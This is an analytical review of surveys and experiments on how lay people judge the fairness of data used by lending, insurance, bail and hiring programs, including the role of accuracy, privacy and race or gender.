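Albach suspected that workers read "relevant" in one of two ways. Some may have taken it to mean that using a feature would make decisions more accurate, and others simply that the feature was fair to use.

To find out what people meant by "relevant", Albach gave 585 new workers the same survey, changing only the statement about relevance to "Using information about their [feature] would increase the accuracy of [domain] decisions". If people had taken "relevant" to mean accurate, the new statement should predict their fairness judgements just as well. If they had taken it to mean fair, the model's predictions should get worse, since "increases accuracy" is harder to mistake for "fair".

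The results supported both readings. For every decision except hospital care, the full model did worse with "increases accuracy" than it had with relevance, so at least some people had probably used "relevant" to mean fair. But "increases accuracy" alone still predicted judgements well, and in most cases better than any combination of the other seven properties.

A further 592 workers took a version with neither statement. If relevance had been drawing attention away from the other properties, those properties should have predicted judgements better in this version. But the model improved for only two of the six decisions, by less than 0.01% each time. Within the model, reliability and causing the outcome did gain weight for nearly all decisions, and causing disparity gained weight for a few. So when people could no longer call a feature irrelevant, the model reflected slightly more of their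 concern for protected groups.

Albach concludes that most respondents took "relevant" to mean "increases accuracy", and that people mainly consider this when they judge a feature. One reason to doubt this is that the main survey used only workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, while the follow-ups accepted anyone with a good record on at least 1,000 tasks. If the newer workers answered less carefully, the model would have got worse regardless of what "relevant" means. Albach compared a small batch of such workers with the masters and found no significant differences, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

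The other problem, as in 2018, is that people may judge a feature's fairness first and then rate its accuracy to match. Replacing one word with another doesn't rule this out.

The appendix gives another way to test whether people took "relevant" to mean "fair". If they did, they would have answered both questions alike, and the two consensus scores for each feature would match.

| Feature | Consensus on relevance | Consensus on fairness |
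|---|---|---|
| Age (insurance) | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Number of emergency discharges (hospital care) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Gender (insurance) | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Criminal history of friends and family (bail) | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Workers in Albach's study agreed much more about whether friends' and family's records are fair to use than about whether they are relevant. In 2018, two-thirds of workers called the use of these records unfair. If most of Albach's workers did too, some of them must have thought the records unfair without thinking them irrelevant. For loans, the two levels of agreement are close for nearly every feature. People seem to separate relevance from fairness more for some decisions than for others.

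### Exceptions among women and non-white respondents

Because the sample was mostly white and male, Albach repeated the analysis without white respondents and then without men. Nothing important changed for most decisions, but there were two exceptions.

When white respondents were excluded, neither relevance nor "increases accuracy" had a significant effect on judgements about hospital care in the full models. In the original survey, relevance alone still predicted these judgements better than the other properties combined. In the survey that asked about accuracy, the best single predictor was whether the feature can cause the outcome.

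When men were excluded, "increases accuracy" no longer had a special role for insurance. Relevance was the only property that stood out, and the full model did significantly worse with "increases accuracy" than with relevance. Women may have meant something other than accuracy when they called a feature relevant to an insurance rate.

Each exception depends on roughly thirty people per survey, judging by the make-up of the sample. Albach also looked at six decisions, three surveys and two ways of reducing the sample, so one or two odd results could easily arise by chance. The exceptions are a reason to survey larger groups of women and non-white people, but not yet good evidence that these groups reason differently. In neither case did a property about discrimination become the main predictor.

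### If people mainly want accuracy

If Albach is right about what most respondents meant, someone who objects to a bail program's use of school grades is mostly saying that grades don't help predict who will reoffend. That concern goes beyond discrimination, since it applies even if grades are unrelated to race or any other protected trait. But it is a modest concern, because lenders and insurers already have a financial reason to predict well, and a person with only this concern would not object to lenders using grocery purchases if they turned out to predict repayment.

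Computer scientists often describe a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because removing features that people consider unfair usually makes a program less accurate. Albach also concludes that removing those features could make the program seem less fair if people think accuracy is part of fairness.

This goes further than the evidence. The surveys show that people who think a feature improves accuracy also tend to call it fair, but they don't show that improving accuracy would change anyone's mind. A better test is to tell people that a feature improves accuracy and see whether they then call it fair. The companion to the 2018 bail survey included such a question. Albach notes that the share of people who called the features fair rose only slightly when they assumed greater accuracy, but fell notably when they assumed greater racial disparity. If people cared about almost nothing but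 accuracy, we would expect accuracy to have the larger effect.

If many respondents meant "fair" when they said "relevant", the model would partly be predicting their fairness judgements from those same judgements in different words. Its success would be weak evidence of their reasons, and the odds ratio of 2.47 for relevance in 2018 would overstate how much people care about predictive value.

People probably understood "relevant" as partly predictive and partly moral. Answers to the accuracy question show that beliefs about prediction are closely related to judgements of fairness, and the drop in the model's performance suggests that "relevant" also had some moral meaning. Ratings on a fixed list can't separate the two meanings much further, but people's own explanations can help.

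### What people say in their own words

Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 written answers from the German Internet Panel. The panel draws its members at random from the population, so it represents the public better than volunteers on Mechanical Turk. In July 2021, its members read about computer programs that help with decisions in banking, criminal justice, hiring or unemployment services. They rated how fair this way of deciding was and explained their ratings. The survey's designers did not define fairness, to avoid influencing the answers.

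The researchers could interpret 3,404 of the answers. They sorted the reasons into 23 categories, or codes, and gave each answer up to five. The table shows some of these codes, each as a share of the 4,366 assigned in total.

| Reason | Number of codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every person is different, so one can't compare them | 745 | 17.1% |
| Data capture only part of a person's life | 600 | 13.7% |
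| Only humans should decide about humans | 513 | 11.7% |
| Data may not reflect reality | 252 | 5.8% |
| Data may be out of date | 225 | 5.2% |
| Using the data violates privacy | 222 | 5.1% |
| The program may shut some people out of jobs, credit or other resources | 134 | 3.1% |
| Human decision-makers may be prejudiced | 96 | 2.2% |
| Training data may perpetuate past discrimination against groups | 11 | 0.3% |

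Complaints about incomplete, distorted or outdated data make up about a quarter of the codes. Exclusion from resources, human prejudice and past discrimination together make up less than 6%, and not all of those answers concerned protected groups.

Many people raised worries besides discrimination without being prompted, which is good evidence that they have them. Their answers are weaker evidence of how much they care about discrimination. The scenarios described programs that used, for instance, a CV and information from the internet, and the questions were about the decision process as a whole. A person who would strongly object to the use of race may not have thought of it. The scenario clearly affected what people mentioned, since distorted data and privacy came up more often when the program used information from the internet.

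The most common reason is also hard to fit into Albach's account. One respondent wrote, "You can NOT compare apples with oranges." This could mean that predictions based on other people will often be inaccurate, or that it is wrong to judge someone by what others have done, even if the prediction is accurate.

Privacy and discrimination overlapped in some answers. One respondent argued that political views, religion and sexual orientation are private and that employers should ignore them, even if they find the information on social media. The researchers use this answer to illustrate concern about privacy, but European law also bars employers from discriminating based on religion and sexual orientation.

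In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) showed people without expertise in AI a program that rates applicants' credit from 20 features, and asked which features were crucial for assessing its fairness. They spent nearly two hours with each participant. The 26 people in the final analysis chose about six features each. Together they chose every feature except the loan amount, and 25 of them chose both protected traits and other features. The researchers conclude that people look "far beyond legally protected features".

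Nevertheless, the features people chose most often were close to those the law protects. Twenty-one people chose gender, 21 chose foreign-worker status, and 20 chose age. The next most popular feature was whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which 15 people chose. Eighteen people ranked gender, age or foreign-worker status first.

The task also differed from the one in the bail survey. Participants chose features by which the program's *outcomes* should not be biased, not features it should be forbidden to use. The researchers excluded four other people because they judged fairness by which features the program should use, and parts of three more interviews for a similar reason, so the study left out the people who thought most explicitly in terms of process fairness. The study shows that people want to protect applicants from more kinds of bias than the law does, but it can't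 show how many inputs they would ban.

Sixteen participants reasoned that protected traits such as age and gender were not relevant to the decision. One said that lenders shouldn't discriminate by age and should look at "whether or not they can pay back the loan". This person treated irrelevance and discrimination as part of the same objection, and some respondents in the bail survey may have done so too.

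Nine participants complained that certain unprotected features, such as the telephone number, are poor indicators of creditworthiness, which fits the accuracy reading well. But eight objected to prejudging people's choices, for instance by treating one loan purpose as better than another. Some purposes may well predict repayment, so this concern is about neither discrimination nor accuracy.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger American survey, which recruited 777 people online and gave each a scenario about mortgages, hiring, prison sentences or medical insurance. In each scenario, most of those asked to choose between accuracy and avoiding bias preferred accuracy: 80% for prison sentences, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring.

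These figures may not show that the public cares more about accuracy than about discrimination, because the options made accuracy look attractive. The bias was in favour of brunettes, which doesn't call to mind any history of oppression, and avoiding it completely meant accepting "highly incorrect" results. The researchers chose the word "favour" so that people wouldn't feel pressed to give the socially acceptable answer. Some participants explained that favouring one group is better than marginalising another, or that the program would at least be right about everyone else. Participants might have chosen differently if the program had penalised Black applicants.

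The written answers fit Albach's findings better. Participants often described inaccuracy as a kind of unfairness, for example when a low-risk client pays too much for a mortgage. This supports the idea that people see accuracy as part of fairness, not only as a competing goal.

They also connected fairness with privacy and manipulation, often because they feared discrimination. Some thought that revealing information about clients would lead to unequal treatment, and one wanted client demographics kept private so that people would "have a fair chance at obtaining the loan". Others worried that employees could tamper with a program to penalise particular groups. Someone who calls a program unfair because it invades privacy may therefore be worried about discrimination, so counting mentions of privacy will overstate how many people have a concern separate from discrimination.

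## Is lawful data ever judged as harshly as race or sex?

Albach's consensus scores measure how much people agree about a feature, but not whether they object to race more than to, say, credit history. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, Kiviat (2021) had Americans rate protected traits and other personal data on the same scale. Web history, social media activity and grocery purchases aren't named in anti-discrimination law, but on average respondents thought it about as unfair for a lender to use them as to use race or sex.

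Kiviat also told respondents that every type of data helps predict the outcome. If people mainly want accurate decisions, as Albach concluded, respondents should have had little reason to object.

### Sixteen types of data and two companies

Kiviat, a sociologist at Stanford University, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,095 people in February 2019, and she weighted their answers to represent American adults. Her funding came from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, rather than from the industry or campaign groups that often pay for surveys on this subject.

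Each respondent read about two companies, in random order. One was a car insurer that predicts who will file a claim and charges those people more or refuses to insure them. The other was a lender that predicts who will fall behind on a loan and charges them more interest or turns them down. Both descriptions said the company "has done statistical analysis and says each type of information helps predict" the outcome. Respondents then rated 16 types of data for each company, one at a time, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). The averages come from Kiviat's supplement to the article.

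| Data the car insurer uses | Average | Data the lender uses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Paying rent on time | 3.97 |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | Credit score | 3.82 |
| Hard braking and sharp turns | 3.20 | Paying utility bills on time | 3.78 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | Income | 3.58 |
| When the person drives | 2.63 | Paying the TV bill on time | 3.55 |
| Postcode | 2.58 | Paying for childcare on time | 3.54 |
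| Where the person drives | 2.58 | Number of past addresses | 2.89 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | Speeding tickets | 2.75 |
| Income | 2.37 | Postcode | 2.37 |
| Renting or owning a home | 2.24 | Smoking | 2.33 |
| Education | 2.20 | College major | 2.12 |
| Sex | 2.03 | Social media use | 1.99 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | Grocery purchases | 1.97 |
| Race | 1.77 | Sex | 1.94 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | Websites visited | 1.92 |
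| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | Race | 1.86 |

For the lender, the five lowest average ratings are within about an eighth of a point of each other. For the insurer, the average ratings for race, websites, social media and groceries are within a tenth of a point of each other, a difference that could be due to chance. About three-quarters of respondents said it was somewhat or very unfair for a lender to use race, and about as many said the same of an insurer using grocery purchases.

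Respondents rated sex as fairer for the insurer to use than websites, social media or groceries, by margins too large to be chance. Many states let car insurers use sex, but not race, so some people may have been used to it.

Equal averages don't mean that people object equally strongly, because the scale stops at "very unfair". Someone who finds it outrageous to charge Black drivers more, and merely silly to charge people more for buying frozen pizza, might tick the same box for both. Kiviat's results show only that people reject these types of data about as widely as they reject race.

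Concern about grocery data as a proxy for religion or national origin probably does not explain its low ratings. If it did, people should have rated postcode, a much better-known proxy, at least as low. But they rated postcode well above groceries for both the insurer and the lender. Local traffic and theft obviously matter to an insurer, which may have raised postcode's rating there. A similar reason is harder to think of for the lender, yet people still rated postcode 0.4 points higher than groceries.

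### Fair for one company and unfair for the other

Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for a car insurer to consider speeding tickets, but only 33% thought so for a lender. By contrast, 68% thought it fair for a lender to consider credit scores, but only 36% thought so for an insurer. Anti-discrimination law can't explain either difference, since it doesn't name speeding tickets or credit scores for insurers or lenders.

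Ten types of data appeared on both lists. The average ratings of speeding tickets, credit scores and income each differed by more than a point between the two companies, while those of race and sex differed by only 0.09. People's judgment of income seems to depend on what a company does with it, whereas they seem to reject race regardless of its use. The ratings of websites, social media and groceries also differed little, by 0.18 to 0.27. However, Kiviat asked about only two purposes, and people may be happier for a supermarket to use their grocery purchases than for a lender to use them.

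Data about buying groceries and visiting websites received some of the lowest ratings, even though both are choices. Data about smoking, paying bills and speeding did better. Some sociologists had expected people to accept data about behaviour more readily than data about traits, because people can choose how they behave. In the 2018 bail survey, respondents were indeed somewhat more likely to call a feature fair if they thought the defendant could change it by choice.

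A general dislike of monitoring doesn't explain the ratings either. Half of the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to use a device in the car to record how sharply someone brakes and turns. Only about 30% thought it fair to use the same kind of device to record where or when the person drives.

Respondents disagreed most about data in the middle of the table. For example, 36% thought it fair for a lender to consider how many addresses a person has had in the past five years, and 37% thought it unfair. Using data on braking and turning was "very fair" to 20% and "very unfair" to 19%.

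### The night-shift worker and the drug dealer

Kiviat asked respondents to explain some of their ratings in their own words. Everyone explained their ratings of past addresses, for both the insurer and the lender. They also explained one other rating, picked at random from six: credit scores, braking or driving times for the insurer, and utility, television or childcare bills for the lender. Between 174 and 194 people received each of these six questions.

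People who called a use of data fair mostly said the data were related to what the company wanted to predict. A few cited the statistical analysis, but far more gave their own reason why the two should be related, which Kiviat calls *logical relatedness*. One kind of reason was that the situations are alike, so a person who pays the television bill will probably repay a loan. The other was that the data reveal character. One respondent, for instance, thought someone responsible with credit was also likely to drive responsibly. Reasons about character can connect situations that have little in common, which may be why some people accepted speeding tickets as evidence about borrowers.

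People who called a use unfair sometimes said the data were irrelevant, but more often they complained that the data lump together people who differ morally. For example, one person may have moved five times because of evictions, and another because the army kept posting them elsewhere. One respondent said that someone driving at night might be a shift worker or a drug dealer, who "both work at night and shouldn't be judged on the same criteria".

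This resembles the most common complaint in Szafran and Bach's German survey, that people are all different and so can't be compared. Kiviat argues that her respondents had a narrower objection, to groups that included people who had done nothing wrong. They seldom minded when an insurer grouped together everyone who brakes hard, because they thought most people in that group were driving badly.

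That may just be another way of asking for accuracy. Suppose that 8% of daytime drivers and 12% of night drivers file a claim each year. Half of the night drivers are shift workers, who file at a rate of 8%, and the other half are driving home from bars and file at a rate of 16%. An insurer that charges all night drivers for a 12% risk is right about the group as a whole but overcharges the shift workers. Better data could let it distinguish the two groups, which would make its prices more accurate and less objectionable.

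If the shift workers are tired and have a 12% risk too, the insurer's price is accurate for them, but one could still object that they can't choose their hours. Several of Kiviat's respondents reasoned this way, citing medical bills that ruin a credit score, rents that rise until people have to move, and former spouses who don't pay their share of childcare. A person with large medical debts may really be more likely to default, so a complaint that the debts weren't their fault is about blame rather than accuracy.

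Kiviat did not ask anyone to explain their ratings of race, sex, websites, social media or groceries. The two main reasons therefore come from answers about other data, and Kiviat only infers that people rejected grocery data because they saw no connection with insurance claims. Privacy is another plausible reason. Respondents mentioned privacy and harm to minorities or the poor less often than moral differences, but they were explaining their views on data like utility bills. They would probably have mentioned privacy more often if Kiviat had asked about the use of their web history.

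### Did people believe that the data predict anything?

If people cared only about accuracy and believed the companies, they should have rated all 16 types of data as fair. Instead, the average ratings for the insurer range from 1.70 to 4.07. This seems to refute the accuracy reading of Albach's results, but that reading can be defended in three ways.

First, respondents may not have believed the claim they read. The description attributed it to a company with an interest in making it, and some respondents flatly denied it. One wrote that missing a credit card payment, or even losing a house to foreclosure, has no effect on "my ability to drive or how safely I drive". Someone who thinks this can reject the use of credit scores because they want premiums to be accurate.

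Second, the phrase "helps predict" does not specify how well. Respondents could have believed that grocery purchases predict insurance claims only very slightly and that accident history predicts them well, and rated each accordingly.

Third, everyone read the same description, so there was no comparison group that rated the data without it. Kiviat thinks the description probably made the ratings more favourable. If so, grocery purchases would have been rated even lower without it.

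In their written answers, some people accepted the statistics and still objected. One respondent granted that counting past addresses may work for the lender, but said they had moved often when young and never failed to repay a loan. Another thought that judging people by their childcare payments might work statistically and still be "totally unfair" to an individual. Kiviat does not report how many people reasoned this way and how many denied the correlation.

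The survey counts against the view that people will accept any data once a company says it is predictive. But people may still judge data by how predictive they themselves think it is. To separate the effect of a company's claim from that of people's own beliefs, researchers could randomly assign respondents different figures for how much a type of data improves predictions, and ask whether they believe the figures.

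### Dutch house numbers

Machine learning often finds correlations that customers can't make sense of. In the Netherlands, some car insurers charged more if a customer's house number included a letter, as in 10A. Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults about this and other ways of setting premiums. The respondents came from a commercial panel that underrepresented people with only a basic education, who made up 18% of the sample but 26% of the population. Radboud University's AI programme paid for part of the research.

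Respondents read that an insurer sets premiums by predicting claims, and then saw one-sentence examples, such as "The insurer determines the premium based on the postal code of the consumer." They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each practice was fair and that it was logical. The table shows the averages for car insurance.

| Basis for the premium | Fair | Logical |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, from a tracker | 3.30 | 3.22 |
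| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.27 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| Top speed of the car | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| Postcode | 2.14 | 2.26 |
| Gender | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| House number with a letter | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| Odd or even house number | 1.45 | 1.37 |

Respondents rated only the tracker and the price of the car above the midpoint for fairness. (The article's text names top speed instead of price, apparently by mistake.) They thought it less fair to use house numbers than gender, a statistically significant difference. They also objected relatively little to the use of age, another protected trait.

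House numbers could be a proxy for a protected group. Van Bekkum says in Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, an article about his doctoral thesis, that insurers point to statistical links with things like income or local crime. A high number, for example, may indicate a block of flats. But he adds that customers never hear this explanation and see only the difference in price. So probably few respondents objected to house numbers because of their connection with a protected group.

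Ratings of how fair the practices were rose with ratings of how logical they were, which accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness. Whether customers can influence the premium accounted for 54%. Both figures seem to compare respondents rather than practices, so they may partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Agreeing with "I find it logical that the insurer determines the premium like this" could also express approval as easily as a belief about risk, as "relevant" could in the bail surveys.

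One pair of questions separates objections to unequal treatment of the poor from objections to ethnic disparity. Respondents read about a life insurer that charges more in poor neighbourhoods because poorer people die younger, and gave this an average fairness rating of 2.19. They then read the same description with a note that people with a migration background are poorer on average and would therefore pay more, and the rating fell to 1.99. Mentioning the ethnic disparity made people somewhat more critical, but they had mostly objected already. As in the companion to the bail survey, repeating the question may have hinted at the expected answer.

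People also disliked insurance that only members of one occupation can buy. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked about policies for groups such as family doctors, lawyers, hairdressers and the unemployed, and the average rating for each policy was between 1.78 and 1.88. That is close to the rating for pricing by gender, although few anti-discrimination laws protect hairdressers from being refused because of their occupation. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that most of the practices in their survey don't violate non-discrimination law.

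### American polls on lending and insurance data

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covers some of the same types of data as Kiviat's. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults in September and October 2025. Consumer Reports asked them which types of data they would be comfortable letting an AI use to help make financial decisions about them. The options included employment history, location and browser history. The most common answer was "none of them", which 40% chose.

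A third of respondents were comfortable with AI using their credit score, income and shopping patterns to set the interest rate on a loan. Fewer were comfortable with an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums using data from the car (28%) or with loan offers based on location or social media activity (23%).

It is hard to tell how much of this discomfort is about data. Only 20% were comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages, and that question didn't mention any data. Kiviat's scenarios described statistical analysis and did not mention AI, which may be one reason half of her respondents accepted an insurer recording how people brake and turn. Being comfortable with something is also different from thinking it is fair.

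When Consumer Reports asked people to choose up to three priorities for improving financial services, 49% chose data security, 26% chose more accurate calculations and 22% chose less biased decisions. Among Black respondents, who have more reason to expect discrimination, 32% chose less biased decisions. Still, three-quarters of all respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment.

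### Polls on personalised pricing

Insurers and lenders usually vary their prices because some customers are likely to cost them more. A shop has no such reason to charge two people different prices for the same milk, but it may want to know which of them would pay more. *Personalised pricing* means using data about a person to set the price they are charged. Critics call it surveillance pricing, and New York's city council moved to ban it in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026).

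Kiviat chose uses of data that people generally accept, and warned that her results might overstate how relaxed people are about other uses. Several newer polls cover pricing in shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) and the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) come from groups that campaign against surveillance pricing and worked with the pollster Data for Progress. The research companies Talker Research and Ipsos published their own polls, with Ipsos's appearing in *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*.

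| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork Collaborative | US voters; published May 2026 | Companies using personal data to set prices | Nearly 80% call it unfair |
| American Economic Liberties Project | 594 likely voters in Colorado, April 2026 | A ban on using surveillance data to set prices or wages | 78% for, 20% against |
| Talker Research | 2,000 Americans, December 2025 | Personalised pricing compared with fixed pricing | 37% less fair, 30% more fair, 33% about the same |
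| Ipsos | Americans | Whether every buyer should pay the same price | 78% say yes |

The share of people who object ranges from 37% to about 80%, and differences in how the polls worded their questions probably explain much of that range. "Surveillance" sounds sinister, while "personalised" may make people think of discounts. Talker Research also let people say that the two kinds of pricing were about equally fair, which is an easy answer for anyone without a firm opinion. Many people probably lack one, because nearly three-quarters of voters in Colorado had heard little or nothing about surveillance pricing before the pollsters described it.

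People may also be objecting to high prices. Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels* describes a poll for a grocery workers' union that is campaigning for bans. In the poll, 68% of respondents worried that surveillance pricing would make goods more expensive, and 5% expected it to make them cheaper. In the American Economic Liberties Project's (2026) focus groups, many participants at first confused personalised pricing with inflation.

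However, self-interest doesn't explain all of the opposition. In Groundwork Collaborative's poll, 72% said they would accept smaller discounts on average if every customer was offered the same price. If they meant it, they object to unequal prices even when these would save shoppers money. This objection is broader than the one in Kiviat's survey, where most people accepted that a driver with a record of accidents should pay more.

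None of the results in the table compares shopping data with race or sex, so these polls can't show that people find using shopping data as unfair as using race or sex. Most focus group participants distinguished sharply between prices based on market conditions and prices based on "who you are", a phrase that could cover a shopper's race as well as their browsing history.

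## How much do race and gender matter to people's judgments?

Most of the surveys so far asked about features one at a time, without showing respondents how a program would treat different groups. In the 2018 bail survey, beliefs about discrimination barely helped predict which features people called fair, and Kiviat's respondents rated grocery purchases about as harshly as race. Discrimination may look like a minor concern in these surveys only because respondents couldn't see any. Other researchers have asked people directly about the use of race or gender, or shown them how a program's decisions differ between groups.

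Some of these experiments also test whether the objection to using race is absolute. If it is, people should want a program to ignore race even when that harms Black defendants.

### A choice between two bail tools

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) surveyed a sample of 1,009 Americans that matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half chose between a tool that uses race and one that does not, and the other half made the same choice about gender.

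One group of 126 people received no further information. Of those asked about race, 90% preferred the blind tool, and 76% preferred it strongly. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the blind tool. Each question was put to only about 60 people, so the margins of error are roughly 7 percentage points for the 90% figure and 12 for the 65% figure, but the difference between race and gender is too large to be due to chance. More than half of those who wanted the gender-specific tool gave as their reason that women commit fewer crimes.

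A second group, of 120 people, first read a short argument that some experts make against tools that ignore race or gender. In the race version, the argument was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three past arrests are weaker evidence that a defendant is dangerous if he is Black than if he is white. A race-blind tool therefore overestimates the risk from Black defendants. In the gender version, the argument was that a gender-blind tool overestimates the risk from women.

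Nyarko and colleagues scored the answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other tool). For race, the percentages in the first group imply an average of about −2.2. The second group's average was close to 0, so the argument moved opinion by about two points (p < 0.001). For gender, the second group's average was also close to 0, but the first group's was closer to 0 than it was for race, so the change was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

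The researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers and found effects of similar size. They had expected the lawyers' judgments to change less, since lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness as a matter of principle.

An average of 0 means that a short passage was enough to end a near-consensus against using race. Most people could have become indifferent, but the average would also be 0 if half strongly preferred one tool and half strongly preferred the other.

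### Did people want better predictions or better outcomes for Black defendants?

Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people see blindness as a way to protect marginalised groups rather than as a moral rule. The passage about race doesn't establish this by itself, because it combined two reasons for using race, helping Black defendants and making the predictions more accurate. It also described the race-blind tool as discriminatory, attributed this view to experts and included no counterargument.

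Many of the people who chose the race-specific tool mentioned better predictions when they explained their choice. Only two clearly said they wanted more Black defendants released. The researchers suspect that people are reluctant to admit to judging a rule by its results, but perhaps these respondents meant what they wrote.

A third group of 613 people saw release rates but no argument about accuracy, which makes it possible to separate the two reasons. The blind tool always released 50% of Black and 50% of white defendants. Depending on the version, the race-specific tool released 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 70% of Black defendants and, respectively, 70%, 55%, 50%, 45% or 30% of white defendants. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the share of Black defendants it released, so outcomes mattered to people. But support for every version was lower than in the group that read the argument.

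The researchers guess that the argument contained more relatable examples. Another explanation is that the blind tool in these versions already released both groups at the same rate, so a tool that releases 70% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones creates a disparity, which people who want equal outcomes have good reason to reject. In the argument, by contrast, race was used to correct a mistake.

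Nyarko and colleagues also argue that people assume by default that a race-specific tool would harm Black defendants. Their evidence is that respondents who were told of this harm gave almost the same answers as those who were told nothing. However, 90% of those told nothing already preferred the race-blind tool, so support for the race-specific tool had little room to fall.

At the end, respondents chose between two reasons for leaving race or gender out. One was that it is wrong to categorise people this way, and the other was that using race or gender could lead to more Black or female defendants in detention. Only 25% of the group without further information chose the second reason. The argument against blindness had the largest effect on people who chose the second reason, but it also moved people who chose the first. Many respondents seem willing to relax their principle against using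 race.

People can also become more accepting of the use of race and gender when it makes predictions more accurate. Nyarko and colleagues cite an early survey in which Grgić-Hlača's group asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about predicting reoffending. The share who thought it fair to use race rose from 21% to 42% when they were asked to assume that doing so made the predictions more accurate. For gender, the share rose from 26% to 55%. Even then, most workers did not think it fair to use race.

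### Favouring one of two similar people

A program can use race to interpret a criminal record correctly, or to favour one of two people whose records are equally good. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked about the second use in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They described a hiring program to 598 Americans and a bail program to 595.

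Some respondents read nothing about how the program treated different groups. Others read that, among people with similar qualifications or criminal records, it favoured members of historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"), favoured members of historically privileged groups ("discriminatory"), or treated everyone alike ("fair"). The words "affirmative" and "discriminatory" did not appear in the descriptions.

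The version people read accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, setting aside the other things the researchers varied. In both, people preferred the program that treated everyone alike to the affirmative one. For hiring, they still rated the affirmative program above the discriminatory one. For bail, they rated the two about equally badly, and both below the program they knew least about. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the results show that unequal treatment of groups strongly affects people's fairness judgments when they can see it.

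Political views and race made some difference. Liberals rated the affirmative hiring program about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. For bail, the clearer divide was by race, with white respondents more hostile to the affirmative program than everyone else. But these differences accounted for only 2% or 3% of the variation in ratings, far less than the version of the program did.

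In this experiment, telling people that some groups had suffered discrimination in hiring or bail made no significant difference to how they rated the affirmative program. That program preferred one of two people with similar records to make up for past injustice. Nyarko and colleagues' experiment found a large effect from a different argument. There, experts argued that two people with the same number of arrests may not be similar at all. People who want a program to treat similar people alike can accept the experts' argument and still reject the affirmative program.

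### Splitting a loan between two applicants

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang et al., 2020) tested how people combine merit and race by asking how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. Respondents saw each applicant's repayment rate and rated three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, or splitting it in proportion to the rates. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the first applicant 70/110 of the money, or about $31,800, and the second about $18,200.

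The researchers call the proportional split "calibrated fairness". This is different from the group criterion also called calibration, which requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group.

In the first experiment, the 200 respondents were not told the applicants' race. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one, except when the rates were close, at 55% and 50%. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, except when the rates were very far apart.

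In the second experiment, 1,800 people also learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. When the rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, respondents thought it fairer to give the better applicant all the money than to split it equally, but only if the better applicant was Black. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they thought an equal split fairer than giving the better applicant everything, but only if that applicant was white. A third experiment, also with 1,800 people, found a similar pattern in favour of women.

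Saxena and colleagues see this as support for affirmative action. The support is limited, since the proportional split, which ignores race, was generally the most popular option. Race mainly affected which of the other two options people preferred. Still, a person who thought race should never matter would have given the same answers whichever applicant was Black.

### Employers who choose by race

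Kuhn and Osaki (2022), in *When Is Discrimination Unfair?*, studied the same question without an algorithm. They asked 642 Mechanical Turk workers about an employer who has two equally good applicants, one Black and one white, and rejects one because of race. Each worker rated four such decisions from −3 ("very unfair") to 3 ("very fair"). The researchers varied the race of the rejected applicant and the employer's reason.

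| Kind of reason | Weaker justification | Stronger justification |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | The employer doesn't enjoy dealing with people of that race | Customers don't, and might stop buying |
| Prediction | A neighbour complained about workers of that race | Many local businesses supplied reliable statistics |

All of these decisions are disparate treatment, but people didn't judge them all unfair. Ratings of the decisions with stronger justifications averaged slightly above zero, on the fair side, though the average could be zero or just below when the justification was customers' dislike. Weaker justifications lowered the ratings by about 0.9 points, roughly half a standard deviation.

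On average, it made no difference to people's judgements whether the employer acted on dislike or on a prediction, but the quality of the information behind a prediction did matter. Respondents in the bail survey were likewise more willing to accept a feature they considered reliable, and here the same concern affected judgements about race. Someone's view of a race-based decision can therefore depend partly on concerns unrelated to discrimination.

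People also rated decisions against Black applicants as about half a point less fair than the same decisions against white applicants. The difference came from moderates and liberals. Conservatives, on average, rated the decisions as slightly more fair than unfair regardless of who was rejected.

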